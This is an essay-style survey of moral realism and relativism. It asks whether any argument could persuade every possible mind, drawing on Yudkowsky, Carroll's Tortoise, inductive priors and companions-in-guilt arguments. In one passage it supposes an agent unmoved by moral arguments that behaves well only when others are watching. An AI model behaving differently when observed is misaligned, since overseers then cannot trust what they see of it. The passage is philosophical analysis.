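# Moral relativism and moral objectivity: can any moral argument persuade every mind?

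## What it would mean for a moral argument to persuade everyone

Metaethics is the philosophical study of what moral judgments mean, whether any are true, and how anyone could know. One long-running dispute is between moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or feels about them, and moral relativism, the view that moral claims are true or false only relative to a standard, such as that of a person or a society. People on both sides have tied this dispute to persuasion. Some hope to find a moral argument so good that no mind could reject it, and think morality's objectivity depends on finding one. Others doubt that any such argument exists and conclude that morality must be relative.

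Suppose Anna sees her neighbour Victor tormenting a dog because he finds it funny, and she tells him that this is wrong. Victor agrees that the dog is in pain, that nobody gets anything out of it except his own amusement, and that he would hate to be in the dog's place. He has no false belief for Anna to correct, but he still shrugs off her objection.

Victor's shrug could mean two things. He may grant all the facts but not think they make the act wrong, in which case Anna has failed to change his belief. Or he may agree that the act is wrong and go straight back to the dog, in which case she has failed to change what he does. An argument that fixed one of these failures might not fix the other.

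### Four properties of an argument

Suppose Anna spells her reasoning out. Causing pain purely for fun is wrong; Victor is causing pain purely for fun; so what Victor is doing is wrong. This is a valid argument, meaning that the conclusion has to be true if the premises are. Victor can happily admit that and deny the first premise. Whether the premises are true is a separate matter from validity, and so is whether the argument justifies the conclusion for Victor, in the sense of giving him good reason to believe it. Whether he ends up believing it is separate again. Words like "compelling" blur all of this together, but persuasion comes apart from each of the other three properties, in both directions:

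- "Whales are fish, all fish have gills, so whales have gills" is valid, and it persuades nobody who knows what a whale is. "Cruel acts are wrong, this act isn't cruel, so it isn't wrong" is invalid, since an act can be wrong for some other reason, such as dishonesty. People fall for it anyway.
- A correct proof in number theory can start from true premises and still leave a reader unpersuaded if he lost the thread on page three. A jury that believes a lying witness reaches its verdict from a false premise.
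- A heavy smoker can hear excellent evidence that smoking causes cancer, evidence that justifies the conclusion, and go on doubting it. A salesman who argues that a car must be reliable because a film star drives one has given no good reason at all, and he sells cars.

A valid argument with true premises can still fail to justify its conclusion. "Cruelty is wrong, therefore cruelty is wrong" is valid, and if cruelty is wrong, its premise is true, but it gives Victor nothing he didn't already have. Evidence can also justify a conclusion without strictly guaranteeing it, as the smoker's evidence does.

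Persuasion differs from validity and truth because it happens in a particular listener. An argument's validity depends on its form, and the truth of its premises depends on how things are, so neither changes with the audience. Yudkowsky (2008) argues in *No Universally Compelling Arguments* that compulsion belongs to the minds that process an argument, not to the argument on its own. If that's right, and it seems hard to deny, nobody can say whether an argument is persuasive without specifying the listener.

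Some defenders of objective morality will reply that when they call an argument compelling, they mean that anyone who rejects it is making a mistake, perhaps by contradicting himself or ignoring a reason he has, and not that it would persuade everyone. This is a claim about justification, or about what a person's other commitments require of him, so Victor's shrug does not refute it. But its defenders still have to explain what the mistake is, and why Victor is making it if all his beliefs about the dog are correct.

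### Which minds, and what effect

A universally persuasive argument is one that would persuade every mind in a specified class, and most of the difficulty is in specifying which minds the class includes.

The widest class worth discussing is possible minds, meaning all the physical systems that could exist and that take in information, form conclusions and act on them. This excludes rocks and a tape recorder that plays "two and two make five" forever, but includes animals, aliens, machines, and a vast number of minds that nobody will ever meet or build. A narrower class contains only rational agents, which reason consistently from their evidence and take effective means to their ends, whatever those ends are. Some philosophers build more into the word "rational", and how much they add can greatly affect whether an argument could persuade every rational agent. A third class is neurologically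 typical humans, roughly people without a serious brain injury or disorder.

Yudkowsky argues that for any argument, there is some possible mind that would not accept it. He allows that a sequence of arguments might exist that would compel every neurologically intact human, but he regards that claim as philosophically very different from a claim about all minds.

The claim also depends on what effect counts as persuasion, which could mean getting listeners to believe that cruelty for fun is wrong or getting them to stop being cruel for fun. Combining the three audiences with the two effects gives six claims, each beginning "there is an argument such that, having heard and understood it, ..."

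| Audience | Effect on belief | Effect on action |
|---|---|---|
| Every possible mind | ... any mind that could exist would believe that cruelty for fun is wrong. | ... any mind that could exist would refrain from cruelty for fun. |
| Every rational agent | ... any mind that reasons consistently and pursues its ends effectively would believe that cruelty for fun is wrong. | ... any mind that reasons consistently and pursues its ends effectively would refrain from cruelty for fun. |
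| Every neurologically typical human | ... any person without a serious brain injury or disorder would believe that cruelty for fun is wrong. | ... any person without a serious brain injury or disorder would refrain from cruelty for fun. |

The condition about hearing and understanding is needed because failing to persuade someone who is asleep proves nothing about the argument. But understanding an argument must not require accepting it. If Anna says Victor can't have understood her argument only because he still disagrees, she is treating agreement as part of understanding and is no longer making a claim about persuasion.

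An argument that persuaded every possible mind would persuade every rational agent and every typical human, since both are kinds of possible mind. But an argument that persuaded every rational agent might not persuade every typical human. Typical humans hold inconsistent beliefs and put off doing what they know would serve their ends, so most of them are not fully rational agents on the definition above. A long and subtle proof might persuade every consistent reasoner but not a group of tired people, who might instead be persuaded by a heartbreaking story about one dog that leaves some consistent reasoners unconvinced.

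Believing that an act is wrong doesn't automatically stop someone from doing it either, as Victor's second kind of shrug shows. Philosophers disagree about how closely moral belief and motivation are connected. Motivational internalism says that sincerely judging an act wrong necessarily brings some motive to avoid it; externalism denies this. Even if internalism is true, the motive may be weak, so Victor might feel a faint reluctance and torment dogs anyway. Conversely, if Anna argued that the police would fine him, he could well stop without changing his mind about whether tormenting dogs is wrong.

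All six claims contain "every" or "any", so a single unmoved member of the class is enough to refute one of them. A defender may be tempted to save the claim by redefining the class, arguing that because Victor didn't respond to the argument, he can't be fully rational or his brain can't be typical. There may sometimes be independent grounds for saying so, and philosophers' arguments for richer notions of rationality deserve consideration. But if the only test for membership is whether the argument persuades you, the claim means only that the argument persuades everyone it persuades.

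There's one more ambiguity, and it is easiest to see in symbols. Write *P(A, m)* for "argument *A* would persuade mind *m*", and *C* for the class of minds in question. Someone who hopes for a universally persuasive argument hopes that

∃*A* ∀*m* ∈ *C*: *P(A, m)*

In words, there is one argument that works on everybody. A weaker claim swaps the order:

∀*m* ∈ *C* ∃*A*: *P(A, m)*

The weaker claim is that for each mind, some argument would persuade it. A devout neighbour might leave a dog alone after hearing a passage of scripture, and an atheist might do so after a lecture on pain in mammals. This could be true of humans even if no single argument would persuade them all. Someone could perhaps combine the tailored arguments into one very long one, provided that everyone listened to the end and no part repelled people whom another part attracted. The weaker claim also matters less, because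 an argument fitted to one listener may persuade him by relying on one of his false beliefs, which would not justify the conclusion.

### What an unmoved listener could show about moral truth

Suppose that no argument could persuade Victor. Whether this counts against Anna's claim that he is doing something wrong depends on what kind of claim she is making, and the main positions in metaethics disagree about that.

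For a moral realist, Anna's claim can be true even if Victor never accepts it, or if nobody does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) defines a related but slightly stronger view, moral objectivism. Objectivists hold that moral judgments are ordinarily true or false in a universal sense, that some are true, and that people are sometimes justified in accepting the true ones on evidence available to any reasonable and well-informed person. This last condition concerns justification, so it differs from the table's similar claim about what every rational agent would believe. Good evidence can be available to someone without persuading him. A realist who doesn't accept the condition about justification can allow that there are moral truths nobody could discover.

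For a relativist, "what Victor is doing is wrong" is true or false only relative to a standard. In the version called subjectivism, the standard is an individual's, so Anna's judgment may be true by her standard while Victor's denial is true by his. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mostly reserves "relativism" for the standards of groups, but a wider use that includes individuals is also common.

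Two other positions, error theory and expressivism, reject realism without making moral truth relative. Error theorists think Anna is trying to state a moral fact, but there are no moral facts, so all claims of this sort are false. Expressivists think her sentence expresses an attitude, such as disapproval, and does not describe anything. They can still call the sentence "true", but only in the sense that calling a sentence true amounts to asserting it again.

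Relativism comes in three forms that people often confuse. Descriptive relativism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines it, is the empirical thesis that deep and widespread moral disagreements exist across societies and matter much more than whatever agreements there are. Metaethical relativism, as Wong (1998) defines it in *Moral relativism*, denies that any one morality is the true one or has a better justification than all the rest. Normative relativism is about how people should behave. Wong's strong version holds that it is morally wrong to pass judgment on, or interfere with, the practices of people who have adopted a different morality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a milder demand for tolerance, which concerns interference and applies when a disagreement can't be resolved rationally. It adds that most philosophers don't think tolerance follows from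 the other two forms.

A person can hold any one of these without the others. An anthropologist may report that two societies disagree completely about how to treat animals and also think that one of them is wrong. The definitions vary, though. The Encyclopedia of Evolutionary Psychological Science's *Cultural and Moral Relativism* defines descriptive relativism as the hypothesis that moral disagreements are pervasive *and irresolvable*. This adds a sweeping claim about persuasion to what looks like a factual report. Fieldwork can show that people disagree, but it would take much more to show that no argument could ever bring them to agree.

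Likewise, "No argument would move him" is a claim about Victor. It shows that Anna's judgment is not true for everyone only if we add a premise, such as that a moral claim is true for everyone only if some argument for it would persuade everyone. That premise looks bad when stated so plainly, but Yudkowsky describes people who seem to rely on a similar one well outside ethics. They feel that admitting the existence of a mind nobody could persuade that the sky is blue would make the sky's colour a personal opinion.

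Metaethical relativists usually rely on a more modest argument. They suppose that many fundamental moral disagreements have no *rational* resolution, and they argue from this that moral judgments lack the universal authority that objectivists claim for them. Gilbert Harman adds a claim about motives, tying one kind of moral "ought" to reasons that people have only because they share an implicit agreement. This is a much better argument than the one about the sky. Because it concerns justification and reasons, a listener's stubborn refusal to be persuaded isn't enough to establish it.

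### What philosophers believe

Professional philosophers lean toward moral realism and split almost evenly on moral motivation. David Bourget and David Chalmers invited 7,685 philosophers to take the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, and 1,785 of them (23%) completed it. Among those who answered the question on metaethics, 62.1% accepted or leaned toward moral realism, 26.1% accepted or leaned toward anti-realism, and 11.8% gave another answer. On moral motivation, 41.0% accepted or leaned toward internalism and 39.3% externalism, with 22.0% in the "other" category. (The total exceeds 100% because respondents could endorse more than one option.) Internalism's narrow lead may not be firm, because externalism had overtaken it by 2020 in the departments comparable to those in the first survey, in 2009.

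About four in five of the survey's respondents placed themselves in the analytic tradition, and the target group outside the main English-speaking countries included only philosophers who publish in English. The questions offered short labels as answers, so two people who both chose "moral realism" may have meant rather different things by it. On a more detailed question, which fewer people answered, 10.6% favored expressivism and 5.3% favored error theory. Neither question about the status of morality listed relativism as an answer, so the survey gives no figure for how many philosophers are moral relativists.

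## Why no argument moves every possible mind

Of the three audiences, the hope of a universally persuasive argument fails most clearly for every possible mind. Yudkowsky gives two arguments for this in *No Universally Compelling Arguments*. One counts possible minds and gives a rough reason for doubt. The other describes how, for any given argument, one could build a mind that rejects it, which comes much closer to a proof. The two are easy to confuse, and then objections to the counting argument look like objections to both.

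### Counting minds

Yudkowsky had published the counting argument a day earlier, in *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (2008), as a warning against generalising about all minds. Applied to persuasion, it goes like this:

1. Take only the minds that someone could specify completely in a trillion bits or less. There are up to about 2 to the power of a trillion of them.
2. A claim of the form "all minds have property X" is false if even one mind lacks X, so it has about 2 to the power of a trillion chances to be false.
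3. "Argument A would persuade every mind" is a claim of that form.
4. So for any argument A, however convincing it seems to us, there is probably at least one possible mind that rejects it.

A trillion bits is 125 gigabytes, about what a basic smartphone stores, but the number of ways to set those bits has roughly 301 billion digits. The limit only keeps the count finite. *The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) treats all minds as software and proves that there are infinitely many.

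Turning a count into a probability requires further assumptions. Suppose each mind has the same independent chance *p* of rejecting A. Then the chance that *N* minds all accept it is (1 − *p*)^*N*. If *p* is one in a billion, the chance that a trillion minds all accept A is below one in 10^434, and the number of possible minds is far larger than a trillion.

This calculation assumes that *p*, the chance that a given mind rejects A, is above zero. Someone who believes in a universally persuasive argument thinks *p* is exactly zero, because something about being a mind guarantees assent. The chance of unanimity is then 1, however many minds we add. The calculation also treats the minds as independent, which they aren't. If a mind's way of reasoning takes up a tenth of its trillion bits and memories fill the rest, then an astronomical number of the minds in the count differ only in their memories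 and will react to A in the same way.

Some facts hold for every member of an enormous set. A reader commenting under *No Universally Compelling Arguments* pointed out that "all numbers from one to a trillion are positive" also has a trillion chances to be false, yet it is true. Numbers are much simpler than minds, but some claims about all programs are true too. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can work out, for every program, whether it will eventually stop running. If minds are software, no mind can do this either, so the claim that some mind can is false despite having 2 to the power of a trillion chances to be true.

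So the counting argument is a heuristic. If you have no idea what minds must have in common, you should bet against any particular claim about all of them. But if someone claims that every mind must share a feature that guarantees assent to A, you have to examine their reasons, and the count won't help you judge those. Yudkowsky is suitably cautious, writing that the count "would seem to argue" for his conclusion. A later version, *Mind design space is wide* on the explanatory website Arbital, starts from a billion yes-or-no design choices and concludes only that a claim about every possible AI is "much more dubious" than a claim about at least one.

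In *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, Yudkowsky also limits his claim to consistent properties, writing that some mind has "almost any kind of logically consistent property you care to imagine". A believer in universal persuasion can reply that a mind can't consistently understand argument A and still reject it. Counting possible minds can't settle that, but describing a mind that does both might.

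### Building a mind that dissents

When a mind accepts an argument A, the acceptance has to happen somewhere in that mind. Yudkowsky imagines a transistor that outputs +3 volts at the moment of assent. Somebody could build a copy of this mind with a trapdoor under the transistor, so that at the crucial moment a little grey man climbs out and sets the output to −3 volts, which means dissent. This breaks no law of nature, since somebody built the grey man in. To persuade every mind, A would have to persuade this one too, so something would have to stop the grey man. Yudkowsky pictures a little blue woman, whom nobody built, climbing out of nowhere and strangling him.

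The little people are optional, because an electronics student could do the grey man's job with a cheap component called an inverter. The argument needs two premises. One is that whatever a mind believes, decides or does, some physical process in it produces that result. The other is that if one possible system responds to an input in one way, another possible system responds to the same input differently. Call the original mind *m*. The altered mind is then a very short function:

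```
def dissenter(x):
    belief, action = m(x)    # work through x exactly as m does
    if x == A:
        belief = "not convinced"
        action = "carry on as before"
    return belief, action
```

Here *x* is whatever the mind hears. For every input except A, the dissenter responds just as *m* does. When it hears A, it goes through all of *m*'s processing before it reaches a different result, so whatever processing amounts to understanding A in *m* also takes place in the dissenter. This matters because a universally persuasive argument only has to work on minds that have heard and understood it. A mind that deleted A on arrival would be a much worse example, because it would not have understood the argument.

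The function changes both belief and action. If we remove the line that changes the action, the mind rejects Anna's conclusion about cruelty but stops tormenting the dog anyway. If we remove the line that changes the belief, we get Victor's second kind of shrug, in which he agrees that the act is wrong and keeps doing it. A motivational internalist may doubt that this agreement is sincere. But with both lines in place, the dissenter neither believes nor complies, so that objection doesn't apply. No argument therefore persuades every possible mind, whether persuasion means changing what a mind believes or what it does.

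A single dissenting mind is enough to show that an argument doesn't persuade every possible mind, so Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on how probable dissenters are. It also applies to itself, since some possible mind understands it perfectly and rejects it. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky, because he never claimed that his argument would persuade everyone, and it can be correct without doing so.

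### One argument, or all of them

The construction gives us a new dissenter for each argument. With *P(A, m)* again standing for "argument *A* would persuade mind *m*", it shows that

∀*A* ∃*m*: not *P(A, m)*

In words, every argument has some mind that rejects it. This is different from saying that some mind rejects every argument:

∃*m* ∀*A*: not *P(A, m)*

The claim that one mind rejects every argument is much stronger, and the function above doesn't establish it. The function only checks whether *x* is exactly A. If an argument differs from A by even one word, the dissenter responds to it as *m* would, and may well be persuaded.

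A paraphrase doesn't bring back the universally persuasive argument, so this weakness is less serious than it looks. If we count the paraphrase as a new argument, B, then B has a dissenter of its own and isn't universally persuasive either. If we count it as the same argument in different words, which is closer to how philosophers usually talk, then the test should be whether *x* *expresses* A. If *m* can recognise A in its various wordings, so can a mind built on top of *m*.

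A simpler fix is to move the test from the input to the conclusion. We can describe a mind that reasons exactly as *m* does, except that whenever *m* would conclude "cruelty for fun is wrong", it remains unconvinced. Neither a reworded argument nor a new one for the same conclusion will persuade this mind, though it can still be persuaded about other subjects, such as the weather or chess. A single mind can therefore reject every argument on this one subject. We could also imagine a mind that learns by observation but is never persuaded by an argument about anything. I don't see a contradiction in that, but the more subjects on which arguments fail to persuade a mind, the harder it is to say that it understands what it hears. The case against universal persuasion doesn't depend on this more extreme example.

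### The ghost in the machine

Yudkowsky thinks people find this conclusion surprising, or even horrifying, because they imagine a ghost inside the machine, with a core of reasonableness that any truly valid argument would convince. They assume the ghost can treat the mind's design as mere suggestions, and that a good enough argument would lead it to override its own faulty programming.

Yudkowsky had described the same habit earlier that month in *Ghosts in the Machine* (2008), with stories from programming tutors. One student's program kept printing zeroes because it printed the totals before calculating them. When the tutor pointed this out, the student objected that the right solution was logical and the computer should reorder the instructions by itself. Another student had filled his program with comments explaining to the computer what he wanted, because he thought it couldn't understand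 otherwise. Computers skip comments, including the one in the function above. Both students imagined someone inside the computer who would read the program and understand its purpose. Yudkowsky replies that the program is itself the machine's mind, and there is no other mind inside to consider its instructions.

One reader remarked that a different kind of programming language would have put the first student's instructions in order. That's true, and it supports Yudkowsky's point, because such a language reorders instructions only if somebody designed it to.

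A mind can still do things its makers did not foresee. The chess computer Deep Blue played far better than the people who programmed it, although every good move came from its program. A mind can also examine its own design and reject part of it, but it has to use some standard to do so, and that standard comes from how the mind already works. *No Universally Compelling Arguments* argues that removing every assumption and habit of inference from a mind would leave a rock rather than a perfectly unprejudiced thinker.

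This explains Yudkowsky's slogan that compulsion is a property of minds and not of arguments, though the slogan goes slightly too far. Persuasiveness is a relation between an argument and a mind, much as being poisonous is a relation between a substance and an animal. Chocolate is poisonous to dogs and harmless to most people, so it makes no sense to call it poisonous without saying to whom. But chocolate's chemistry still matters, since dogs can eat carrots safely. In the same way, an argument's content is part of the reason it persuades the people it does. The grey man shows that we can always stop an argument from persuading a mind by changing that mind.

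The diagnosis of a ghost probably fits some people and not others. A commenter under the essay objected that the ideal unprejudiced thinker was meant as a standard for how people *should* reason, not as a hidden part of anybody. Someone who thinks of it this way isn't making the student's mistake. Even where the diagnosis is right, it only explains why people believe in universal persuasion, and the reason to think they are wrong is still the construction.

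### Matter, and what counts as a mind

Yudkowsky assumes that every thought takes place in a physical system. A dualist, who thinks that reasoning happens at least partly in an immaterial soul, will reject this. I doubt that it makes much difference, because the function doesn't depend on minds being physical. It requires only that a mind's response to A depends on what the mind is like, and that another possible mind could differ in the relevant way. Most dualists can accept this, since the souls in most religious traditions often refuse good arguments. To block the construction, a dualist would have to hold that every possible soul contains the same reasonable core. This is the ghost again, now as an explicit doctrine, and it would need its own argument.

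Another commenter made a better complaint about the physical perspective, which is that it also covers things that aren't minds. A brick doesn't assent to argument A, so showing that some physical system fails to respond to A shows nothing about minds. Yudkowsky's grey man is a better example than the brick because the construction begins with a mind and changes one response. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether the altered system is still a mind.

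One reader objected that the grey man seems external to the mind, and compared him to a voice-recognition device attached to an upload, which is a copy of a person's mind running on a computer. The device resets the upload to an earlier state whenever someone asks whether the sky is blue. The reader would call the upload a mind and the device something external to it. Similarly, the mind in the machine seems to accept A before a separate device sends out the wrong answer.

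I think this objection works against the grey man as Yudkowsky describes him, but the alteration doesn't have to be a separate device. Suppose *m* accepts A because it gives weight to suffering at many points in its reasoning. We can describe a second mind that gives suffering no weight at any of those points. This mind has no inner part that accepts A and then loses control of the output. Human beings have local quirks like this too. A father may judge the evidence sensibly when other people's sons are accused of theft, but judge it badly when his own son is accused. His fondness is part of how he thinks, and we don't usually describe it as an external device that stops his real mind from reporting that the boy is guilty.

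One commenter objected that Yudkowsky uses "mind" too broadly, to mean something like any computable function, when it should mean a control program that lets an agent achieve goals in the real world. The commenter added that if such agents also have to look after themselves and compete for resources, sufficiently intelligent ones might vary less than humans do.

That may be right about which minds are likely to exist and survive. An agent that couldn't be convinced cliffs are dangerous wouldn't survive long, but it's much less obvious that an agent unmoved by an argument about cruelty would do badly, especially if it behaved well when others were watching. Universal persuasion would also require competition to make such agents impossible, and at most it makes them rare. As a last resort, someone could declare any deviant system "by definition" not a mind. In *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*,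 Yudkowsky remarks only that he has seen people try this. Building acceptance of A into the definition would make the claim empty, because it would be true only by definition.

### Is the result trivial?

The most natural objection to the essay is that all of this is true but nobody ever denied it. One commenter argued that only a straw man would deny that irrational minds are possible, since we meet them every day. The commenter thought the serious view was that some arguments would compel any *sufficiently rational* mind.

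Ballantyne (2013), in *Knockdown Arguments*, gives this complaint some scholarly support. He begins with Robert Nozick's joke about an argument so powerful that anyone who refuses its conclusion dies, then asks what philosophers mean by a knockdown argument. He rejects the idea that it is one all experts accept, because experts may all accept a terrible argument if they share a bias, and some may never have heard of a good one. After several revisions, he settles on a definition based on what people ought to believe. An argument is knockdown if it would be strongly irrational not to accept it, for anyone who understands it and has no reason to doubt that they do. The second condition excludes people like his Claire, who follows the argument perfectly but wrongly believes, on good evidence, that she has just swallowed peyote. If a biased audience resists a knockdown argument, Ballantyne says,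 the complaint should go to the audience.

The grey man doesn't count against knockdown arguments in Ballantyne's sense. A mind that accepts the premises of a valid argument, sees that the conclusion follows and still rejects it because of a trapdoor is about as irrational as a mind can be. If people who hope for an irresistible moral argument only ever mean what Ballantyne means, then nobody holds the view that Yudkowsky has refuted.

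But some people do seem to hold something close to it. Yudkowsky, writing for people interested in building advanced AI, complains about those who think any such machine must discover the one true morality, so nobody needs to program it in. He names the novelist John C. Wright, who devoted tens of pages of a science fiction novel to a morality that must persuade any AI. He also describes a gentler hope, which he held when he was younger, that an AI free of its makers' flaws would arrive at virtue by itself. One reader replied in the comments that his own "Great Moral Principle" would win over any rational and sufficiently intelligent AI that had no other goals. These people mostly add a word like "rational" or "advanced", so they aren't talking about every possible mind. But they do expect an AI to reason its way to values that nobody built in, and the construction is useful against that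 expectation.

Yudkowsky concludes that wherever we locate validity, justification or objectivity, it can't depend on an argument that compels all physically possible minds. He doesn't say that morality is a matter of opinion, and his conclusion supports relativism no more than it supports the hope of an irresistible proof. Knockdown arguments in Ballantyne's sense wouldn't guarantee truth. Ballantyne thinks that nineteenth-century physicists plausibly had one for the luminiferous ether, a medium that was supposed to carry light but doesn't exist.

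The triviality objection is right that the interesting claim is about rational minds. But this helps the defender less than it seems to, because a dissenter need not be as foolish as the one with the trapdoor. We can build a mind that, like Victor, accepts that Anna's argument is valid but rejects its first premise, and adjusts its other beliefs to fit. A defender who calls this mind irrational can't point to any error in its logic.

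## Logic, induction and mathematics under the same test

Minds can dissent about geometry, arithmetic or the next ball drawn from an urn as stubbornly as consistent dissenters like Victor do about ethics. Hardly anyone thinks this makes those subjects matters of opinion, so someone who thinks that unpersuadable minds count against ethics alone has to say what else is different about ethics.

### The Tortoise's notebook

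The classic example from logic is a comic dialogue by Lewis Carroll, who was a mathematician as well as the author of the *Alice* books. In Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), the Tortoise takes a small piece of reasoning from Euclid:

- (A) Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) These two sides of the triangle are both equal to the same thing.
- (Z) These two sides are equal to each other.

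The Tortoise accepts A and B but doesn't accept that Z has to be true if they are, and he challenges Achilles to force him, by logic, to accept Z. Achilles asks him to grant the missing link:

- (C) If A and B are true, Z must be true.

The Tortoise grants C at once, and Achilles writes it in his notebook. But the Tortoise still doesn't accept Z. Achilles protests that anyone who accepts A, B and C must accept Z. The Tortoise replies that this is one more "if" statement, which he'll happily grant as soon as Achilles has written it down:

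- (D) If A and B and C are true, Z must be true.

The Tortoise then grants D, still refuses Z, and asks Achilles to write down E. When the narrator passes by some months later, the notebook is nearly full. The Tortoise has counted 1,001 steps so far and expects several million more.

The Tortoise accepts every premise Achilles offers but doesn't draw the conclusion, Z. He fails to follow *modus ponens*, the rule that allows anyone who accepts both P and "if P, then Q" to infer Q. Achilles keeps turning this rule into another premise, but nobody can infer anything from premises without using a rule. No number of added premises can therefore replace a rule of inference.

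Yudkowsky (2008), in *Created Already in Motion*, describes the same gap in terms of machinery. A mind has to contain a process that adds Y to its beliefs whenever it believes X and "if X, then Y". A rock with both sentences carved into it would never infer Y, however many more sentences you added. Yudkowsky extends the point to action using the invented word "fuzzle". Suppose a mind believes that pulling a toddler off the train tracks is fuzzle. It will leave the toddler there unless it is built to do the things it labels fuzzle, and adding the belief that doing fuzzle things is fuzzle won't help. Victor's second kind of shrug, in which he agrees that the act is wrong and goes back to the dog, looks a lot like this.

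According to Abeles and Moktefi's (2017) introduction to *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, the dialogue received no published response in Carroll's lifetime, although logicians had responded immediately to a puzzle he published the year before. It is now a classic text in the philosophy of logic, but it would be unreasonable to conclude from it that the two sides of the triangle are equal for Achilles and unequal for the Tortoise.

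### Three people and an urn

People who reason flawlessly can also fail to persuade each other, so the problem isn't limited to minds like the Tortoise's, which are easy to dismiss as unable to reason. Yudkowsky's *Inductive Bias* (2007) illustrates this with an urn, and the example works equally well with slightly different numbers.

An urn holds twelve balls, each red or white. Someone draws them one at a time without putting them back. The first five are four red and one white. Ines, Boris and Clara have different convictions about how the balls got into the urn, and each works out the chance that the next ball is red.

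Ines thinks that whoever filled the urn picked a number *p* at random between 0 and 1 and then gave each ball a chance *p* of being red. She doesn't know *p*, but four reds out of five make a high value more likely. If she averages over every possible value of *p*, weighting each by how well it fits the draws, she gets Laplace's rule of succession. As Zabell (1989) sets it out, after *r* reds in *m* draws the chance of another red is (*r* + 1)/(*m* + 2). Here *r* is 4 and *m* is 5, and with both integrals running from 0 to 1 the calculation is

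∫ *p*⁵(1 − *p*) d*p* ÷ ∫ *p*⁴(1 − *p*) d*p* = 1/42 ÷ 1/30 = 5/7

Boris is sure that the urn began with six red balls and six white ones. Four reds and one white have gone, so two of the seven remaining balls are red, and his answer is 2/7.

Clara is sure that each ball independently had a 1/4 chance of being red. She thinks the colour of one ball carries no information about any other, so the draws have not changed her answer of 1/4.

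| | Before any draw | After 4 red, 1 white | After 6 red, 0 white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines (Laplace's rule) | 1/2 | 5/7 | 7/8 |
| Boris (began with 6 red, 6 white) | 1/2 | 2/7 | 0 |
| Clara (each ball 1/4, independently) | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

All three have seen the same balls, and none has made a mistake in probability theory. They differ in what they believed before the first draw, which statisticians call their prior. Yudkowsky remarks in a comment under *Priors as Mathematical Objects* (2007) that updating beliefs by the rules of probability guarantees a kind of consistency but not correctness, just as five maps of a city can match each other and still be wrong about the city.

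No sequence of draws will change Clara's mind, because she is certain of her view. If all twelve balls turned out to be red, she would call it a fluke that happens in about one urn in 17 million, and she would give 1/4 again for the next urn filled in the same way. If she were 99% sure of her view and gave the other 1% to Ines's, five reds in a row would leave her 63% confident that Ines was right, because that run is about 171 times as likely on Ines's view.

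Boris would at least have to give up his view if he saw a seventh red ball. Someone else might always subtract Laplace's answer from 1, and so expect red less the more often it appears. This person agrees with Boris after four reds and a white, but no run of draws contradicts the method. After a hundred reds in a row, it gives the next ball a 1/102 chance of being red. In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagines asking such people why they stick to a method that always fails, and they give its past failures as their reason.

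This answer is annoying because we defend induction in the same way. We expect the future to resemble the past because that expectation has worked in the past. Yudkowsky admits that his justification is circular, but he thinks we should still examine our ways of reasoning using the best reasoning we have, because there is nothing else to examine them with.

One might hope to do better by insisting that everyone start with no opinion at all. Neth (2026), in *Gruesome predictions*, shows why this doesn't settle the matter. Suppose we are about to look at two emeralds, each of which is green or blue, and the first turns out to be green. There are at least three ways of having been even-handed beforehand:

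- We could have treated the four possible sequences (green-green, green-blue, blue-green and blue-blue) as equally likely. The chance that the second emerald is green is then 1/2, exactly what it was before we looked. This is Clara's kind of prior with 1/2 in place of 1/4, and it never learns anything.
- We could have given a third each to "both green", "both blue" and "one of each". Green-green then has probability 1/3 and green-blue only 1/6, so the chance of a second green rises to 2/3.
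- We could have used the word "grue", which applies to an emerald that is either green and observed first or blue and observed second. If we give a third each to "both grue", "neither grue" and "one of each", the chance of a second green falls to 1/3.

Neth points out that people who grew up with "grue" and its opposite, "bleen", would define "green" in terms of them and might find our word the odd one, so the oddness of "grue" doesn't by itself show that the third option is cheating. We could demand that the order of the colours make no difference to the probabilities, which rules out the grue prior once there are three or more emeralds, but grue speakers could make the matching demand in their own vocabulary and rule out our prior. Neth suggests one reason to side with green: an emerald's colour doesn't depend on when somebody looks at it. This is surely true, but it is already a belief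 about emeralds, so a person who relies on it isn't starting without any beliefs.

### A consistent mistake about arithmetic

Mathematical proofs persuade people who accept the axioms. A mind could accept all the standard axioms of arithmetic and add the axiom that the standard ones contradict each other. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, implies that if the standard axioms are consistent, adding this one produces no contradiction. The mind would believe that somebody could derive 0 = 1 from the standard axioms. It would never find the derivation, but it could always say that the derivation must be longer than any it has checked.

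Most mathematicians would call this mind mistaken, although they couldn't catch it in a contradiction. They would object much less to someone who rejected Euclid's parallel postulate, which says in effect that through a point off a line there is exactly one line parallel to it. Rejecting the postulate leads to other consistent geometries, which mathematicians study alongside Euclid's. They ask which geometry is true only when they mean which one describes physical space.

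So a consistent dissenter is sometimes wrong and sometimes just talking about something else, and his consistency doesn't show which. This is awkward in ethics both for realists, who would like Victor to resemble the mind that is wrong about arithmetic, and for relativists, who would like him to resemble the non-Euclidean geometer.

### The parity argument

Some possible minds, and perhaps some actual people, would go on believing that the Earth is less than 10,000 years old whatever evidence they saw, but it would still be about 4.5 billion years old. In the same way, the wrongness of cruelty doesn't become a matter of opinion just because some minds could never be persuaded of it.

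This is the simplest version of the parity argument, and it seems decisive against someone who infers relativism directly from Victor's shrug. But it only removes an objection to moral objectivity. An astrologer could say just as fairly that stubborn sceptics don't refute astrology.

Philosophers have a more ambitious version, which they call a "companions in guilt" argument. The idea is to defend morality by showing that the objections to it would also condemn something we can't give up. Cuneo (2007), in *The normative web*, uses epistemic facts as the companion. These are facts about what people have good reason to believe. His core argument runs:

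1. If there are no moral facts, there are no epistemic facts.
2. There are epistemic facts.
3. So there are moral facts.
4. If there are moral facts, moral realism is true.
5. So moral realism is true.

To support the first step, Cuneo lists the features of moral facts that people find suspicious. They apply to us regardless of what we want, they fit awkwardly into a scientific picture of the world, they don't seem to explain much, and people disagree about them endlessly. He argues that epistemic facts have all of these features too. To support the second step, he points out that someone who denies that there are any good reasons for belief can't consistently offer us a good reason to agree.

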